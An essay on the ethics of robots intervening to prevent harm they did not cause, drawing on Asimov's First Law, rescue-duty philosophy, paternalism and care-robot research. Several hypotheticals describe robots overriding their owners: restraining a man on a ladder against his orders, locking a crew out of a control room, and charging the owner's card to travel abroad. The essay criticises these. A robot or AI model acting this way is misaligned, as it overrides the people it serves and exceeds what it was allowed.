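# Whether robots should physically intervene to prevent harm they did not cause

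## What would the "through inaction" clause require of a robot?

A robot intervenes physically when it uses its body, or a vehicle or device it controls, to change what happens to a person in danger. It might push someone out of the way of a car, catch a person who falls, or stand in a doorway. The best-known rule on the subject is the First Law that the American science fiction writer Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots. It bars them from injuring people and from letting people come to harm by doing nothing. Whether real robots should follow the part about doing nothing, when they did not cause the danger, is a question of ethics and law as much as of engineering.

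A one-minute video released in October 2026 by the Chinese company Unitree Robotics is a good illustration of what the clause would require. It shows a humanoid robot, the H2-X "Kung Fu Legend Guardian", mostly performing acrobatics and kicking scrap cars, but also attempting rescues. The robot lifts the front end of a car off a trapped dummy and confronts a man with a knife. In the most awkward scene, a car rolls slowly toward a dummy representing a child, and the robot dives in to save it. *Unitree Unveils Fearsome Bodyguard Robot* (Landymore, 2026) points out that the dive sends the dummy flying onto the pavement, and that a real child would probably have suffered brain damage.

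Unitree has not said whether the H2-X acted on its own, followed a remote operator or ran through pre-programmed moves, or how it would know when to step in without an order. Press reports also differ on the knife scene. The robot scares off a staged attacker in Landymore's account, disarms him in Free Press Journal's *'Please Use The Robot Safely & In A Friendly Manner'* (2026) and shields the victim in Global Times' *Unitree unveils H2-X 'Kung Fu Legend Guardian'* (2026). The company has given no price, and general sale looks unlikely, according to TechRadar's *Unitree reveals its H2-X bodyguard robot*. Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, told a conference the day after the release that a breakthrough in "physical AI" would most likely come within one to three years, so the H2-X presumably does not embody it yet. According to Free Press Journal, the company advises onlookers to stay two to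 three metres away, even though the robot's job is to grab people in an emergency.

So the video is poor evidence that a robot can rescue anyone, but it does show what a rescue by a robot would involve, including hurting the child.

### The wording of the First Law

Asimov worked out his Laws of Robotics with the editor John W. Campbell in 1940 and first published them in the 1942 story "Runaround". The First Law begins "A robot may not injure a human being" and continues with the inaction clause, "or, through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm". The Second Law requires robots to obey human orders and the Third requires them to protect themselves, but both give way to the First. An Asimov robot that sees someone in danger must therefore help even if its owner has told it to stay put, and even if helping will destroy it.

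The ban on injury and the inaction clause require very different machines. A robot can comply with the ban by standing still or getting out of the way. Agility Robotics has built a humanoid that does something similar, dropping to its knees when a person comes round the corner. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) described this as cowering. A kneeling robot is unlikely to injure anybody or to pull a child out of the road. The inaction clause requires a robot that watches people, predicts what will happen to them and moves toward them quickly, just when a cautious designer would want it to stop.

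The two requirements can also conflict in a single act. Asimov described such a case in his first robot story, "Robbie", before he had published any Laws. A tractor is about to run down a little girl, Gloria, and her robot snatches her up without slowing, which knocks the breath out of her. Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, a study that treats the stories as a thought experiment in design, reads the scene as a judgment that a winded child is better than a crushed one. That judgment is obviously right, but it does not come from the First Law. Read strictly, the Law forbids the robot's only two options, since grabbing Gloria injures her slightly and doing nothing allows her to come to harm.

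Ranking the ban and the clause would solve this, but the Law joins them with "or" as equals. Asimov supplied a ranking four decades later in the novel *The Robots of Dawn* (1983), where a character explains that "harm through an active deed outweighs, in general, harm through passivity". The character adds that this holds when all else is roughly equal. In a rescue it hardly ever is, since people rescue each other because the harm they expect to prevent is much worse than the harm they risk doing.

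Engineers would rather put numbers on the trade. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, gives what he calls a primitive form of the calculation, for a car that must choose between trajectories:

$$f(X)=\sum_{x\in X}s(x)\,P(x\mid X)$$

Here *X* is the set of possible outcomes of a choice, *s(x)* is the severity of outcome *x*, and *P(x | X)* is its probability given that choice. The car calculates the sum for each choice and picks the choice with the lowest total. Goodall thinks the main technical difficulty is estimating the probabilities, and the main moral difficulty is setting the severities, because someone has to rate death, injury and a dented bumper on the same scale.

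In the case of the child and the car, suppose the robot's dive always works and always causes an injury of severity *h*. If the robot stays where it is, the car will hit the child with probability *p* and cause an injury of severity *H*. Under the formula, the robot should dive when *h* is less than *pH*. If the dive is a tenth as bad as the collision (an invented figure), the robot should dive whenever the chance of a collision is above 10%. The formula counts an injury the robot inflicts the same as one it permits, so it removes the distinction between the ban and the clause. Restoring the ranking in *The Robots of Dawn* requires multiplying *h* by some weight, which the First Law does not specify. A weight of three would raise the threshold from 10% to 30%. A slow car, like the one in Unitree's video, is a bad occasion for a dive at any weight, because both *p* and *H* are smaller than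 they would be with a fast car.

### What the clause leaves open

The clause does not define "harm," which might mean death, a broken hip, a bruise, or humiliation. In Asimov's story "Liar!", a mind-reading robot concludes that the truth would hurt people's feelings, so it tells them what they want to hear. A designer can exclude hurt feelings from the definition, but a robot that hauls an adult away from a kitchen shelf in front of guests has arguably harmed that person by humiliating them.

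The clause also sets no threshold for how likely harm must be before a robot has to act. A robot that waits until it is certain someone will be hurt on the stairs or in the bathtub will always be too late. If it acts on a small chance of harm, it will often grab people who were in no danger (a false intervention), but if it waits for better evidence, it will sometimes fail to stop a preventable injury (a missed intervention). Clarke raises a harder version, in which the robot must choose between a likely minor harm to one person and an unlikely grave harm to another, and finds that Asimov's stories do not answer it consistently.

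The First Law covers every human being equally, whether owner or stranger, but Asimov's characters do not always follow it that way. One robot tells a man that if his safety conflicts with someone else's, it must guard his. Elsewhere, robots protect the larger number of people, because weighing each person's merits would take so long that the robot would never act. A company that sells a robot to "serve and guard" its owner, as Free Press Journal quotes Unitree's pitch, has chosen a different rule from the First Law.

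The clause does not specify what means a robot may use to prevent harm. Clarke notes that a robot which must physically restrain someone also has to choose how much strength to apply. The Third Law makes the robot itself expendable, but the clause does not cover the other harms a rescue can cause, such as wrecked property, danger to a bystander or a person's loss of freedom. For example, a robot could prevent nearly all of an old man's falls by locking him in a padded bedroom. Asimov does offer one limit, which is that a robot need not destroy itself trying to prevent harm it knows it can't prevent.

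That limit, like the rest of the clause, depends on what the robot knows. In Clarke's example, a robot without first-aid training might lift an accident victim and break the person's spinal cord while obeying the Law as well as it knew how. A character in Asimov's *The Naked Sun* complains that roboticists leave out the crucial qualification that a robot can only avoid what it *knows* to be injury and only has to prevent harm it *knows* about. The amendment is fair to the robot, but a manufacturer could meet it by fitting worse sensors. A usable specification would have to state what the robot should be able to notice and what it should do in response.

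### Where a literal reading leads

Goodall replaces "robot" with "automated vehicle" in the Laws and applies them literally. The car may not brake suddenly, even to avoid a crash, because that gives the passengers whiplash. It might not go into gear at all, because leaving the driveway carries some risk of injuring someone. He borrows a parallel from surgery, where a robot under the same rule could not make the first incision of a life-saving operation.

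These examples mostly show the effect of the ban on injury, which leaves the machine doing nothing. The inaction clause, taken literally, would have the robot intervening constantly, because someone within reach is always about to come to some harm. The car that the ban kept in the driveway would have to leave it if a neighbour needed a lift to hospital. A household robot would hide the cigarettes and cut up the steak. Asimov saw this too. In "Reason", a robot shuts the human crew out of a control room because it can hold an energy beam steadier than they can, and as Clarke reads the story, the First Law *requires* it to keep them out.

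Nobody would build a robot this literal, and Goodall thinks Asimov meant the Laws to show the flaws in such rules. Goodall also thinks adding exceptions is close to futile on the road, because new situations keep arising and someone would have to decide the right answer to each in advance. Deleting the clause also causes problems, as in "Little Lost Robot" (1947), where a robot without it could drop a heavy weight above a person, knowing it could catch the weight in time, and then let it fall. Designers of real robots can keep the clause, drop it or narrow it, but to narrow it they need to decide which situations it should cover.

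### An accident, a choice and an attack

A child runs into the road in front of a car. Neither the child nor the driver intends any harm, the child does not understand the danger, and a robot on the pavement has perhaps a second to act. There seems to be no reason in principle for the robot to hold back, but it may not be able to judge the situation in time, and it may do more damage than the car.

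An elderly man climbs a stepladder in his kitchen to change a light bulb. He knows that a fall could put him in hospital. The household robot has offered to do the job, and he has told it to leave him alone. The robot may well be right about the risk, and it has plenty of time to intervene, but the man has chosen to take that risk.

A man with a knife threatens a woman in the street. This time the danger comes from another person's decision, and a robot that protects her may have to hurt him. But the First Law protects him as much as it protects her. Clarke points out that even if a robot could tell the attacker from the victim, it might have no basis in the Law for taking sides, and could end up holding the woman back if she defended herself.

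### From a warning to a grip

In each of these situations, the robot's possible responses range in strength from giving a warning to holding a person, so it does not have to choose between tackling someone and doing nothing.

| Response | Child and car | Man on the stepladder | Knife attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | Shout, flash lights at the driver | Tell him the ladder is not locked | Tell the attacker that the police are coming |
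| Call for help | Too slow | Ring a relative or neighbour | Ring the police |
| Remove the hazard | Signal the car to stop, if it can receive a signal | Take the ladder away, or change the bulb first | Take the knife |
| Block the way | Stand between the child and the road | Stand in front of the ladder | Stand between attacker and victim |
| Push or catch | Shove the child clear | Catch him if he falls | Shove the attacker back |
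| Hold | Grip the child's arm at the kerb | Hold him so that he cannot climb | Pin the attacker down |

The order roughly follows how much force each response applies to a person's body. Taking the knife, for example, means a struggle. Quietly taking away the man's ladder ranks as milder than catching him as he falls, even though only catching him respects his decision to climb. The milder responses also take time, and the robot has almost none in the road case.

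The inaction clause requires a robot to escalate when its first response fails. A robot that warns the man and then watches him fall has still allowed him to come to harm, so it must try stronger responses until the danger is over or the ban on injury prevents it from going further. The clause contains no instruction to use the mildest response that works, which a sensible designer would include.

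In the stepladder case, the ban on injury may never prevent the robot from intervening. Philosophers distinguish negative duties not to do something to others, such as injure or restrain them, from positive duties to do something for others, such as rescue them. The inaction clause is a sweeping positive duty, while the ban on injury is a narrow negative duty that doesn't cover restraint. A robot that holds the old man gently by both arms injures nobody. The Second Law would require it to obey his order to let go, but the First Law takes priority. Asimov's robot would therefore hold him for as long as he wanted to climb.

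The clause also applies regardless of what the robot is for. A protective robot is sold or assigned to keep people from harm, as Unitree appears to intend with the H2-X. A bystander robot, such as a delivery robot on the pavement or a humanoid that stacks crates, happens to be present when danger arises. It would be natural to expect more of the protective robot, just as most people would expect more of a lifeguard than of a sunbather, but the First Law gives both robots the same obligation. So every warehouse humanoid would need a rescuer's vision, strength and training, and its owner would have to accept that it stops work whenever someone nearby looks unsteady on a ladder.

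## Is there a duty to rescue when the rescuer is a machine?

Giving a warehouse robot the same duty to rescue as a lifeguard robot sounds like an oversight on Asimov's part, but there is a respectable argument for it. Philosophers often explain the limits on people's duty to rescue by what a rescue costs the rescuer, and a robot does not seem to have anything to lose. Written out, the argument is:

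1. Anyone who can prevent grave harm at small cost ought to do so.
2. What limits a person's duty to rescue others is that rescue can cost the rescuer safety, time and liberty.
3. A robot has no safety, time or liberty of its own to lose.

It would follow that a robot should rescue people wherever it can.

The best-known case for a duty of easy rescue comes from the Australian philosopher Peter Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*. A man walking past a shallow pond sees a child drowning. He ought to wade in, because muddying his clothes hardly matters next to a death. Singer draws a strong and a weak version of a principle from this case. The strong version requires people to prevent something bad unless that means sacrificing something "of comparable moral importance". The weak version requires them to prevent something *very* bad if they can do it without sacrificing anything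 morally significant. Both versions require the man to rescue the child.

Even the strong version requires less than the inaction clause, which covers any harm and sets no limit on what the rescuer must sacrifice. Singer also counts doing something "wrong in itself" as a sacrifice, so a rescuer may not knock one child into the water to reach another.

In Christoph Bartneck's podcast episode *The Laws Of Robotics* (2021), the philosopher Sean Welsh imagines a household robot that passes a drowning child on its way to buy milk. Its owner has given it no instructions about children. Welsh says people would think badly of the robot if it just carried on to buy the milk. They surely would, but it is less clear that they should blame the robot.

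### Who would have the duty?

*Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of the field, repeats the philosopher James Moor's classification of machines into four kinds: those that merely have ethical effects, those with safety built in (such as a good autopilot), those that calculate explicitly about right and wrong, and those that could make ethical judgments and justify them competently. Only the last kind seems to have responsibilities, and a robot could pull a child out of a pond without being able to justify its judgments.

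Francis and Karhu (2023) argue in *Getting machines to do your dirty work* that today's autonomous systems cannot have moral duties at all. They allow that machines may in some sense have things they ought to do, and cite the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's suggestion that a toaster ought to toast bread. In that sense, a robot built to fetch milk ought to fetch milk. But failing to do what it ought to in this sense only makes a machine bad at its function, and a milk robot that leaves a child to drown may still be excellent at fetching milk.

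If a robot gets the child out of the pond, it may not matter that it has no duty to do so. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins, two critics of "artificial moral agents", argued that ordinary safety engineering is enough if the aim is only to keep machines from harming people, and that only a human being will do if the aim is a machine that really cares about people. Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson replied in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019) that they want machines that behave in an ethically responsible way, which includes more than preventing harm and does not require emotions. For the pond, though, safety engineering seems good enough. Rescue could be a product feature that people decide to include, as they did with airbags in cars, without asking whether the device has a duty.

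So the duty has to belong to people, and there are three obvious candidates. The first is the maker, who decides what the robot will do at a pond, probably years before it reaches one. In *The New Trolley Problem*, a paper on driverless cars, the philosopher Fiona Woollard argues that programmers have to make the machine do something in an emergency, and that making it intervene requires no more agency of them than making it stay out. Intervention may be much harder technically, as it certainly is in the case of a pond.

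The owner, at home waiting for the milk, cannot have a duty to act on an emergency he knows nothing about. If the robot sends him a picture and asks whether to go in, he is in the position of Singer's passer-by, except that he can help without getting his clothes muddy. The same is true of a remote operator who sees the child through the robot's camera and controls its arms ten metres from the water. The operator probably has the clearest duty of anyone, since she knows what is happening, can do something about it and is in no danger.

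No potential rescuer is excused because others also fail to act. Singer thinks a passer-by's obligation to save a drowning child is obviously no weaker when other people are standing around the pond doing nothing.

### Doing harm and allowing harm

A robot that walks past a drowning child allows the child to die but does not kill the child. Most people think doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, which is a large part of why they accept a strict ban on injuring others but only a fairly loose duty to help them.

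Philosophers disagree about how to distinguish doing harm from allowing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Philippa Foot held that people do harm when they start the sequence of events that leads to it, or keep that sequence going when it would otherwise have stopped. They allow harm when they remove an obstacle to the sequence or fail to stop it. Foot thought the distinction mattered because rights against interference are generally stronger than rights to help.

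Foot applied the distinction between killing and letting die to the driver of a runaway trolley who can steer into one person or into five. The driver kills somebody either way, so he should kill fewer. Thomson then replaced the driver with a bystander at a switch, who must choose between killing one person and letting five die. Many people still think the bystander may turn the trolley, which the distinction alone cannot explain. In 2008 Thomson changed her mind about the bystander. She argued that few people would turn the trolley onto themselves to save five, and that someone who wouldn't should not turn it onto a stranger. Fitzpatrick replied that morality cannot demand such extreme self-sacrifice. That is a good reply for a human bystander, but it does not apply to a robot, which should stand in front of the trolley if that would stop it.

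Woollard's own account explains why the robot is different. A snake has bitten Bob, who will die unless he gets to hospital. In one version, a boulder blocks the road, and Bob can clear it only by pushing it down a slope onto Victor, who is trapped there. In the other, the boulder is already rolling toward Victor, and Bob could stop it with his car but would then reach the hospital too late. Both men's lives are at stake in each version, yet most people think Bob may drive on in the second but may not push the boulder in the first.

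Woollard explains both judgments by what belongs to whom. When Bob pushes the boulder, an unbroken chain of events runs from his action to Victor's body, so he imposes on Victor. A rule that required Bob to stop the rolling boulder would impose on Bob, because it would put his car and his life at Victor's disposal. If something really belongs to a person, others may not use it whenever they like, and the owner does not have to hand it over whenever they need it more. Woollard gives the example of her laptop, which would hardly be hers if she had to type strangers' work on it whenever this helped them more than it harmed her.

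On this account, the distinction between doing and allowing harm protects potential victims from being harmed and potential rescuers from having to serve everybody else. Only the protection for victims matters when the potential rescuer is a machine. Woollard imagines a driverless car taking a dying passenger to hospital down a narrow road when it comes to a pedestrian trapped in its path. The car must stop, just as a human driver must, even though the passenger will then die, because the pedestrian's body belongs to the pedestrian.

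A right to stay out of a rescue is much harder to justify for a machine than for a person. Woollard draws on the philosopher Christian List, who thinks machines could have rights only as a university does, because their having rights benefits beings who matter in themselves. It is hard to see who would benefit from giving this right to an empty car. Another philosopher, Geoff Keeling, described a motorcyclist skidding toward a crowd. A driverless car could stop him only by accelerating into him and killing him, and Keeling thought it too demanding to require this of the car. Woollard replies that an empty car contains nobody on whom the requirement could be too demanding. She leaves open whether killing the motorcyclist would be permissible. If it were, and if owners had legal protection and engineers could manage it, she thinks a government could reasonably require such cars to save the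 most lives as a condition of being allowed on the road.

Something like Woollard's split appears in *MoralityGym* (2026), a benchmark of moral choices for AI agents. One of its rankings puts avoiding personal harm to humans first and reducing the number of humans harmed second, with avoiding harm to the agent itself close to the bottom. The deontological "constitution" in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026), a list of moral principles, instead permits the agent "to pursue personal ends" even when it could do more good elsewhere. That permission is sensible for a person who would rather finish a novel than volunteer at a shelter, but it would cover a robot that passed the pond to fetch milk only if the robot had a personal interest in the milk.

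Some philosophers deny that the distinction matters. James Rachels compared Smith, who drowns his young cousin in the bath, with Jones, who means to do the same but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Rachels thought Jones no better than Smith. Jonathan Bennett suggested that killing seems worse than letting die mostly because it is usually easier to avoid. Warren Quinn replied to cases like Rachels's that the distinction concerns how much justification an act needs, so an unjustified killing and an unjustified failure to rescue can still be equally bad. The milk robot is hard to defend on any of these views. If Rachels or Bennett is right, failing to make an easy rescue is about as bad as a push, and if Woollard is right, the robot lacks what entitles people to hold back.

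### Is it only cost that limits the duty?

The claim that the sacrifice required of the rescuer limits the duty to rescue rests on more than intuition. Philosophers call an act supererogatory if it is good to do but not wrong to leave undone. Roger Crisp, writing in the New Statesman (2022), suggests that this idea appeals to people because so many others are in serious need that a duty to help as much as possible would require major sacrifices from most of the better-off. People want to balance morality against self-interest. A robot has no self-interest, so this reason for limiting the duty would not apply to it.

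Some acts seem optional even though they involve no overall sacrifice. *Supererogation, Sacrifice and The Limits of Duty* argues against the view that going beyond duty always involves sacrifice, and Woollard gives an example in an interview, 3:16am's *on doing and allowing harm*. She has a moral reason to run a marathon for a life-saving charity, and although training would be hard, on balance it would make her healthier and happier. Still, nobody is entitled to demand that she justify not running. If that is right, a rescuer can be free to decline even when helping involves no overall loss, so showing that robots lose nothing does not show that they must help.

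This objection probably fails for the robot itself. The marathon is optional, it seems, because Woollard's life is hers to direct, and a robot has no life to direct. The objection may still apply to the robot's owner, who does have one and bought the robot to make it easier.

### Who pays for the rescue?

If a robot delivering milk goes into a pond to rescue someone, the milk arrives late or not at all, and the water may damage the robot's electronics. Someone other than the robot has to pay for both.

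Woollard thinks people have much weaker grounds for refusing the use of their property than of their bodies, and that their grounds for refusing the use of property depend on the terms on which society lets them own it. A country could therefore make it a condition of sale that household robots interrupt an errand to save a life, and buyers would know this in advance.

Francis and Karhu point out that programming a machine gives it a disposition, which it may never act on or may act on many times. A company selling 100,000 vehicles cannot ignore a kind of emergency that each has a 0.01% chance of getting into, even if programmers thinking about a single vehicle might be tempted to. The chance that none of the vehicles ever gets into that emergency is $0.9999^{100{,}000}$, or about 0.0045%.

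Suppose that a country has 100,000 household robots, each with a 0.01% chance per year of passing a drowning person it could save. (All figures in this example are invented.) The robots would save about ten people a year. If every rescue destroyed a $20,000 robot, the bill would be $200,000 a year, or $2 per owner. Most owners would willingly pay that, particularly those with small children. Francis and Karhu argue that a policy gains some justification if it is in everyone's interest before anyone knows who will lose by it. Owners whose robots were destroyed would lose, but an insurance pool could replace the robots.

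The cost depends heavily on how often the robots make mistakes. If they jumped in by mistake a hundred times for every real rescue, and were ruined each time, it would rise to about $200 per owner, excluding any harm to swimmers hit by the robots.

Preparing robots for rescues might well cost more than the rescues themselves. Every robot would have to be able to recognise drowning, enter water and lift a struggling child, although hardly any would ever need to. If this added $1,000 to the price of each robot, and robots lasted five years, owners would spend $100 million to save about fifty people, or $2 million each. That may be worth paying, but fences and swimming lessons might save more children for the same money. Having the robot phone for help would be far cheaper, since a household robot probably has a connection already.

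A general duty to rescue would also require robots to watch constantly for people in danger. It would be odd to require a robot to save every drowning child it noticed but not to look at the pond as it crossed the park. However, a robot that looks for trouble on every errand examines everyone it passes, and some of those people would rather it did not. The duty would therefore burden bystanders as well as the robot's buyer.

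People may also change their behavior once they know what the robots will do. Francis and Karhu imagine police robots with a publicly known policy of answering any hostage-taking with lethal force, which might deter all kidnappings. Publicity could instead undermine a rescue policy. Some parents would watch the pond less closely, and teenagers would soon discover that they could make a $20,000 robot jump into a lake by falsely shouting for help.

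### A different errand, a farther pond, more children

A robot that stops to rescue someone may put its owner's life at risk, even if the robot itself has nothing to lose. Suppose it is carrying insulin to an owner who will die without it, and stopping to save a child from a pond would take too long. The owner is in Bob's position. He could choose to give up his life for the child, but morality does not seem to require it, and it makes little difference that a robot is carrying the insulin instead of Bob driving himself. The robot is therefore permitted to walk past the pond, but not to trample a second child lying on the path.

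A robot that is carrying a person raises a related problem. Woollard considers a driverless car that could prevent a crash by putting itself and its passenger in the way. This would endanger the passenger, even though, strictly speaking, she is not being asked to do anything. Her claim to stay out of the rescue therefore becomes a claim that the car should not harm her.

Singer thinks it makes no moral difference whether a person in need is ten yards or ten thousand miles away, except that it may be easier to tell what a nearby person needs. Welsh applies this to robots. A machine bought to wash clothes and mow the lawn might decide to go to Africa to rescue children, and charge the trip to its owner's card. Welsh reasonably says that people don't want to pay for such a robot.

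Singer could answer that this is a problem with what people want, not with his principle. He says something similar about the objection that his principle would have everyone working full time to relieve suffering, which he takes as a criticism of ordinary standards. But even if the owner ought to send the money, it does not follow that his robot may send it for him. Jeff McMahan describes a client whose accountant, through a misunderstanding, is about to sign away 10% of the client's income to save lives in a remote village. The client phones to stop him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this looks like a clear case of allowing harm, not doing it. An owner who recalls his robot from the airport is in much the same position.

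An owner might also recall a robot that is already rescuing a child from a pond. McMahan holds that withdrawing help merely allows harm if the person withdrawing it also provided it, and if the help either has not started working or needs continued effort. By that test, an owner who orders the robot to put the child down and fetch the milk only allows the child to drown, but an owner does harm by ordering the robot to take back a float that is already supporting the child and needs no further attention. Both orders would be monstrous, so a robot should not use this distinction to decide whether to obey.

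If two children are in the pond, the robot can rescue one and go back for the other. But if a child falls in every morning, the robot's owner will never get the milk it was sent for. Singer allows that human rescuers may have to hold back so as not to wear themselves out, but a robot only has to recharge, so the limit has to come from its owner's claim to use it. Woollard thinks people must make substantial sacrifices in an emergency they are personally involved in, provided that their bodies remain *for the most part* at their own use. Owners should have a similar, though probably weaker, claim to the use of their robots. They can tolerate losing an occasional errand, but if a child falls in every morning, the pond needs a fence, and a lifeguard until the fence is built.

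Five robots standing idle on the bank would not excuse a sixth from attempting a rescue. But if one of them is already in the water, less remains to be done, and Singer agrees that this changes what the others ought to do. Robots could have an advantage over a human crowd here, because they could agree by radio in a fraction of a second which of them goes in and which calls the ambulance.

### Lifeguards and passers-by

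A lifeguard's duty avoids most of these difficulties. The lifeguard has trained for the job and agreed to do it at a certain pool during certain hours. The pool pays the lifeguard to watch the swimmers, and they expect to be watched. Francis and Karhu are presumably right that machines have no obligations, special or otherwise, so if the lifeguard is a robot, the duty belongs to the pool's operator, who owes the swimmers a competent lookout and uses the robot to provide it.

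A role can also require a robot not to rescue someone. If a man falls off a ladder across the street, a lifeguard robot should call an ambulance and stay where it is, because leaving would endanger the twenty swimmers it is there to protect. Under the inaction clause, every time the robot saw someone in trouble, it would have to work out where in the neighbourhood it could prevent the most harm.

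Welsh draws a similar line between a robot servant and a robot citizen. The servant does the job its owner bought it for, while the citizen would take on everybody's problems, and he does not think people are ready for robot citizens. Under a strict version of this distinction, the milk robot would go past the pond without stopping, which can't be right either. An off-duty human lifeguard who walks past a drowning child does something terrible. Everyone has a duty to carry out an easy rescue, and her job adds to that duty.

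The makers and owners of bystander robots have a duty of that more modest kind. They need not send their robots out looking for people to save, or make every robot able to swim. But a milk robot that detects a child in trouble in the water should at least stop, shout and call for help, and it is hard to think of a decent reason to build one that doesn't. It should wade in only if it is likely to get the child out without making things worse, but in that case the possible loss of the milk or the robot is not a good enough reason to hold back.

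## When may a robot stop a person from taking a risk?

A robot that wades into a pond to save a drowning child is helping her do what she wants. The man on the stepladder has told his robot to leave him alone, so stopping him would be paternalism, which means interfering with people for their own good without their consent.

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill gave the classic example of acceptable interference in *On Liberty* (1859). A man is about to cross a bridge that inspectors have found unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill thinks that a public officer, or anyone else, may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty consists in doing what one desires, and the man "does not desire to fall into the river".

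Mill thinks passers-by may seize a man who is about to cross a bridge only if the bridge is unsafe and there is no time to warn him. If harm is only possible, Mill thinks they should warn the man and then let him cross, because only he can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. The exceptions are children, people who are delirious, and people too excited or absorbed to think properly. Even when both conditions are met, Mill only permits passers-by to seize the man, whereas the inaction clause would require a robot to do it.

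Mill's rule for an uncertain danger is to warn the person and not to stop him, but it doesn't cover cases where there is no time for a warning. This matters for robots because they are seldom certain. Suppose the bridge has a one-in-three chance of collapsing and the man is about to step onto it. He may be in the river by the time he has heard the warning. The natural extension of Mill's rule is to hold him just long enough to tell him about the bridge, and then let go.

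### Ignorance, incapacity and emergencies

The philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished soft paternalism, which means stopping people who do not understand a risk or are not choosing freely, from hard paternalism, which means stopping people who understand the risk and freely choose to take it. He accepted only the soft kind, in which he included stopping people briefly to find out whether they are acting voluntarily.

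Ignorance is the easiest problem to fix, since a one-sentence warning is usually enough. Once the man has heard the warning, the justification for holding him ends. If he answers that he knows about the bridge but his dog is on the other side, and the robot keeps holding him, it has moved from soft paternalism to hard paternalism.

Explaining a risk to someone who is incapable of judging it does not make them capable. A two-year-old can hear the word "hot" and still reach for the pan, so the robot may have to keep intervening for as long as the danger lasts.

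In an emergency, nobody has time to find out whether the person understands the risk. Most people who step onto a broken bridge presumably don't know it is broken, and stopping the occasional one who does delays him by only a few seconds. In a kitchen, most people probably do know the risks they take. If a man climbs the same wobbly stool three times a day, knowing that it wobbles, a robot that held him for ten seconds each time to check would hold him for about three hours a year. A robot that may stop people to ask whether they understand a risk therefore has to remember their answers.

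### Five questions for a designer

A designer could turn all this into five questions for a robot to work through when people put themselves at risk:

1. Do they know about the risk?
2. Are they able to decide whether to take it?
3. Is the harm grave and near?
4. Would a milder response do?
5. Have they agreed beforehand that the robot may step in?

The robot should first determine whether the person knows about the risk and can decide whether to take it, rather than add all the answers up into a score. If the person knows and can decide, the robot may warn them and offer help, but it may not stop them unless they have agreed to be stopped, however bad the injury would be. If they do not know or cannot decide, the robot may use only as much force as the harm justifies, and none if a milder response would work. If the robot cannot tell, it should ask, or stop the person briefly if there is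 no time to ask.

The man on the stepladder knows the risk, and nothing suggests that he is unable to decide whether to take it. So the robot may warn him and offer again to do the job. It may also catch him if he falls, for Mill's reason that he doesn't want to land on the floor. If the robot notices a crack in the ladder that he can't see, he is like the man at the bridge, and the robot may hold him for the few seconds it takes to tell him. If he looks at the crack and still decides to climb, the robot must let him.

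The questions of whether a person understands a risk and is able to decide about it hardly restrict a robot when that person is a small child. In *The crying shame of robot nannies*, Sharkey and Sharkey (2010) imagine a robot that takes matches out of a child's hands, gets between a child and a fire, or holds a child back. They admit it would be hard to object if the robot stopped a girl from running into heavy traffic, but they worry that the same robot might take away her doughnuts to keep her from becoming obese.

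The robot should not confiscate the child's doughnuts, because the harm is years away and the robot can tell her parents instead. Her lack of understanding is not enough to justify it, since she understands obesity no better than traffic. The Sharkeys also mention restraining a child from doing something "naughty", but that should not count as a reason if nobody is going to get hurt. *The Rights and Wrongs of Robot Care* (Sharkey and Sharkey, 2012) adds that children need to explore to develop normally. A robot nanny should therefore not prevent every bruise, so "grave" has to mean something like a burn or a broken bone.

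The 2012 chapter also illustrates why even a robot that recognises hazards perfectly needs information about the person to decide how to respond. An elderly person opens a drawer full of sharp kitchen knives. Ordinarily, it would be absurd for a carer to leap up and restrain her. If she has a diagnosis of severe suicidal tendencies, restraining her may be appropriate and even obligatory. If she has dementia but is well enough to live at home, even a warning could be out of place, depending on how advanced the dementia is. With a young child, the carer should put the knives out of reach.

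For people with dementia, a milder response often works. *Granny and the robots*, another paper by the Sharkeys, describes a smart home that the engineer Roger Orpwood and colleagues adapted for one man with dementia, after consulting his daughter and care workers at length. The system turned off the cooker and taps if he left them on, but he could override it. If he went near the front door at night, he heard a recording of his daughter encouraging him to go back to bed. If he left anyway, the system alerted staff in the building. Nothing in the flat held him or locked him in, and he slept better and was incontinent less often.

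### Robots that confine and robots that stand by

The Sharkeys' paper on old people describes a case much like the stepladder one, in which a robot gently restrains someone from climbing on a chair to reach a cupboard. They fear "a slippery slope towards authoritarian robotics". Mill similarly thought governments were more likely to abuse the power to prevent crimes than the power to punish them, because officials can describe almost any freedom as making some offence easier. A robot could treat almost anything people do at home, including getting out of bed, as making an accident more likely.

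Draper and Sorell (2017), in *Ethical values and social care robots for older people*, start from the freedom of the person the robot looks after. In earlier work for a European project developing a care robot, they had proposed six values for such robots, including safety and privacy, and argued that autonomy should prevail when these conflict. They then presented four stories about a care robot to 21 focus groups of older people and carers, 123 participants in total, in France, the Netherlands and Britain.

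The participants mostly agreed that old people should make their own decisions, and they disliked pushy robots. In one story, a robot keeps telling a woman with leg ulcers to move around and put her leg up. Some participants imagined it standing in front of her television until she complied, and the groups disapproved. They also worried that endless reminders might simply wear her down. Mill would make sellers label poisons, because buyers cannot wish not to know what they are buying, but a label doesn't interrupt people with repeated reminders.

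The participants made an exception for Louis, a 75-year-old who falls about once a week. He does not want his robot to tell his daughters-in-law when he falls, because he can usually get up with its help. Recently he couldn't get up, spent several hours on the floor and got an infection. In every group, the predominant feeling was that the robot should call for help even if Louis didn't want it to. Many would have given him time to get up first and let him choose whom it called, but they would not have let him switch the alarm off.

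Participants found it incongruous for a robot carer to be in the room and do nothing. This is a serious objection to the view that a robot respects people by leaving them alone. The Sharkeys accept a version of it, writing that a person controlling a robot would be irresponsible not to use it to stop a child or an old person from walking into traffic.

But calling for help only reduces Louis's privacy somewhat and leaves him free to move. The robot didn't grab anyone in any of the four stories, so people who want it to telephone may still not want it to hold him down. The robot in the stories was also meant for people whose minds worked reasonably well, so the findings are a poor guide to cases of severe dementia.

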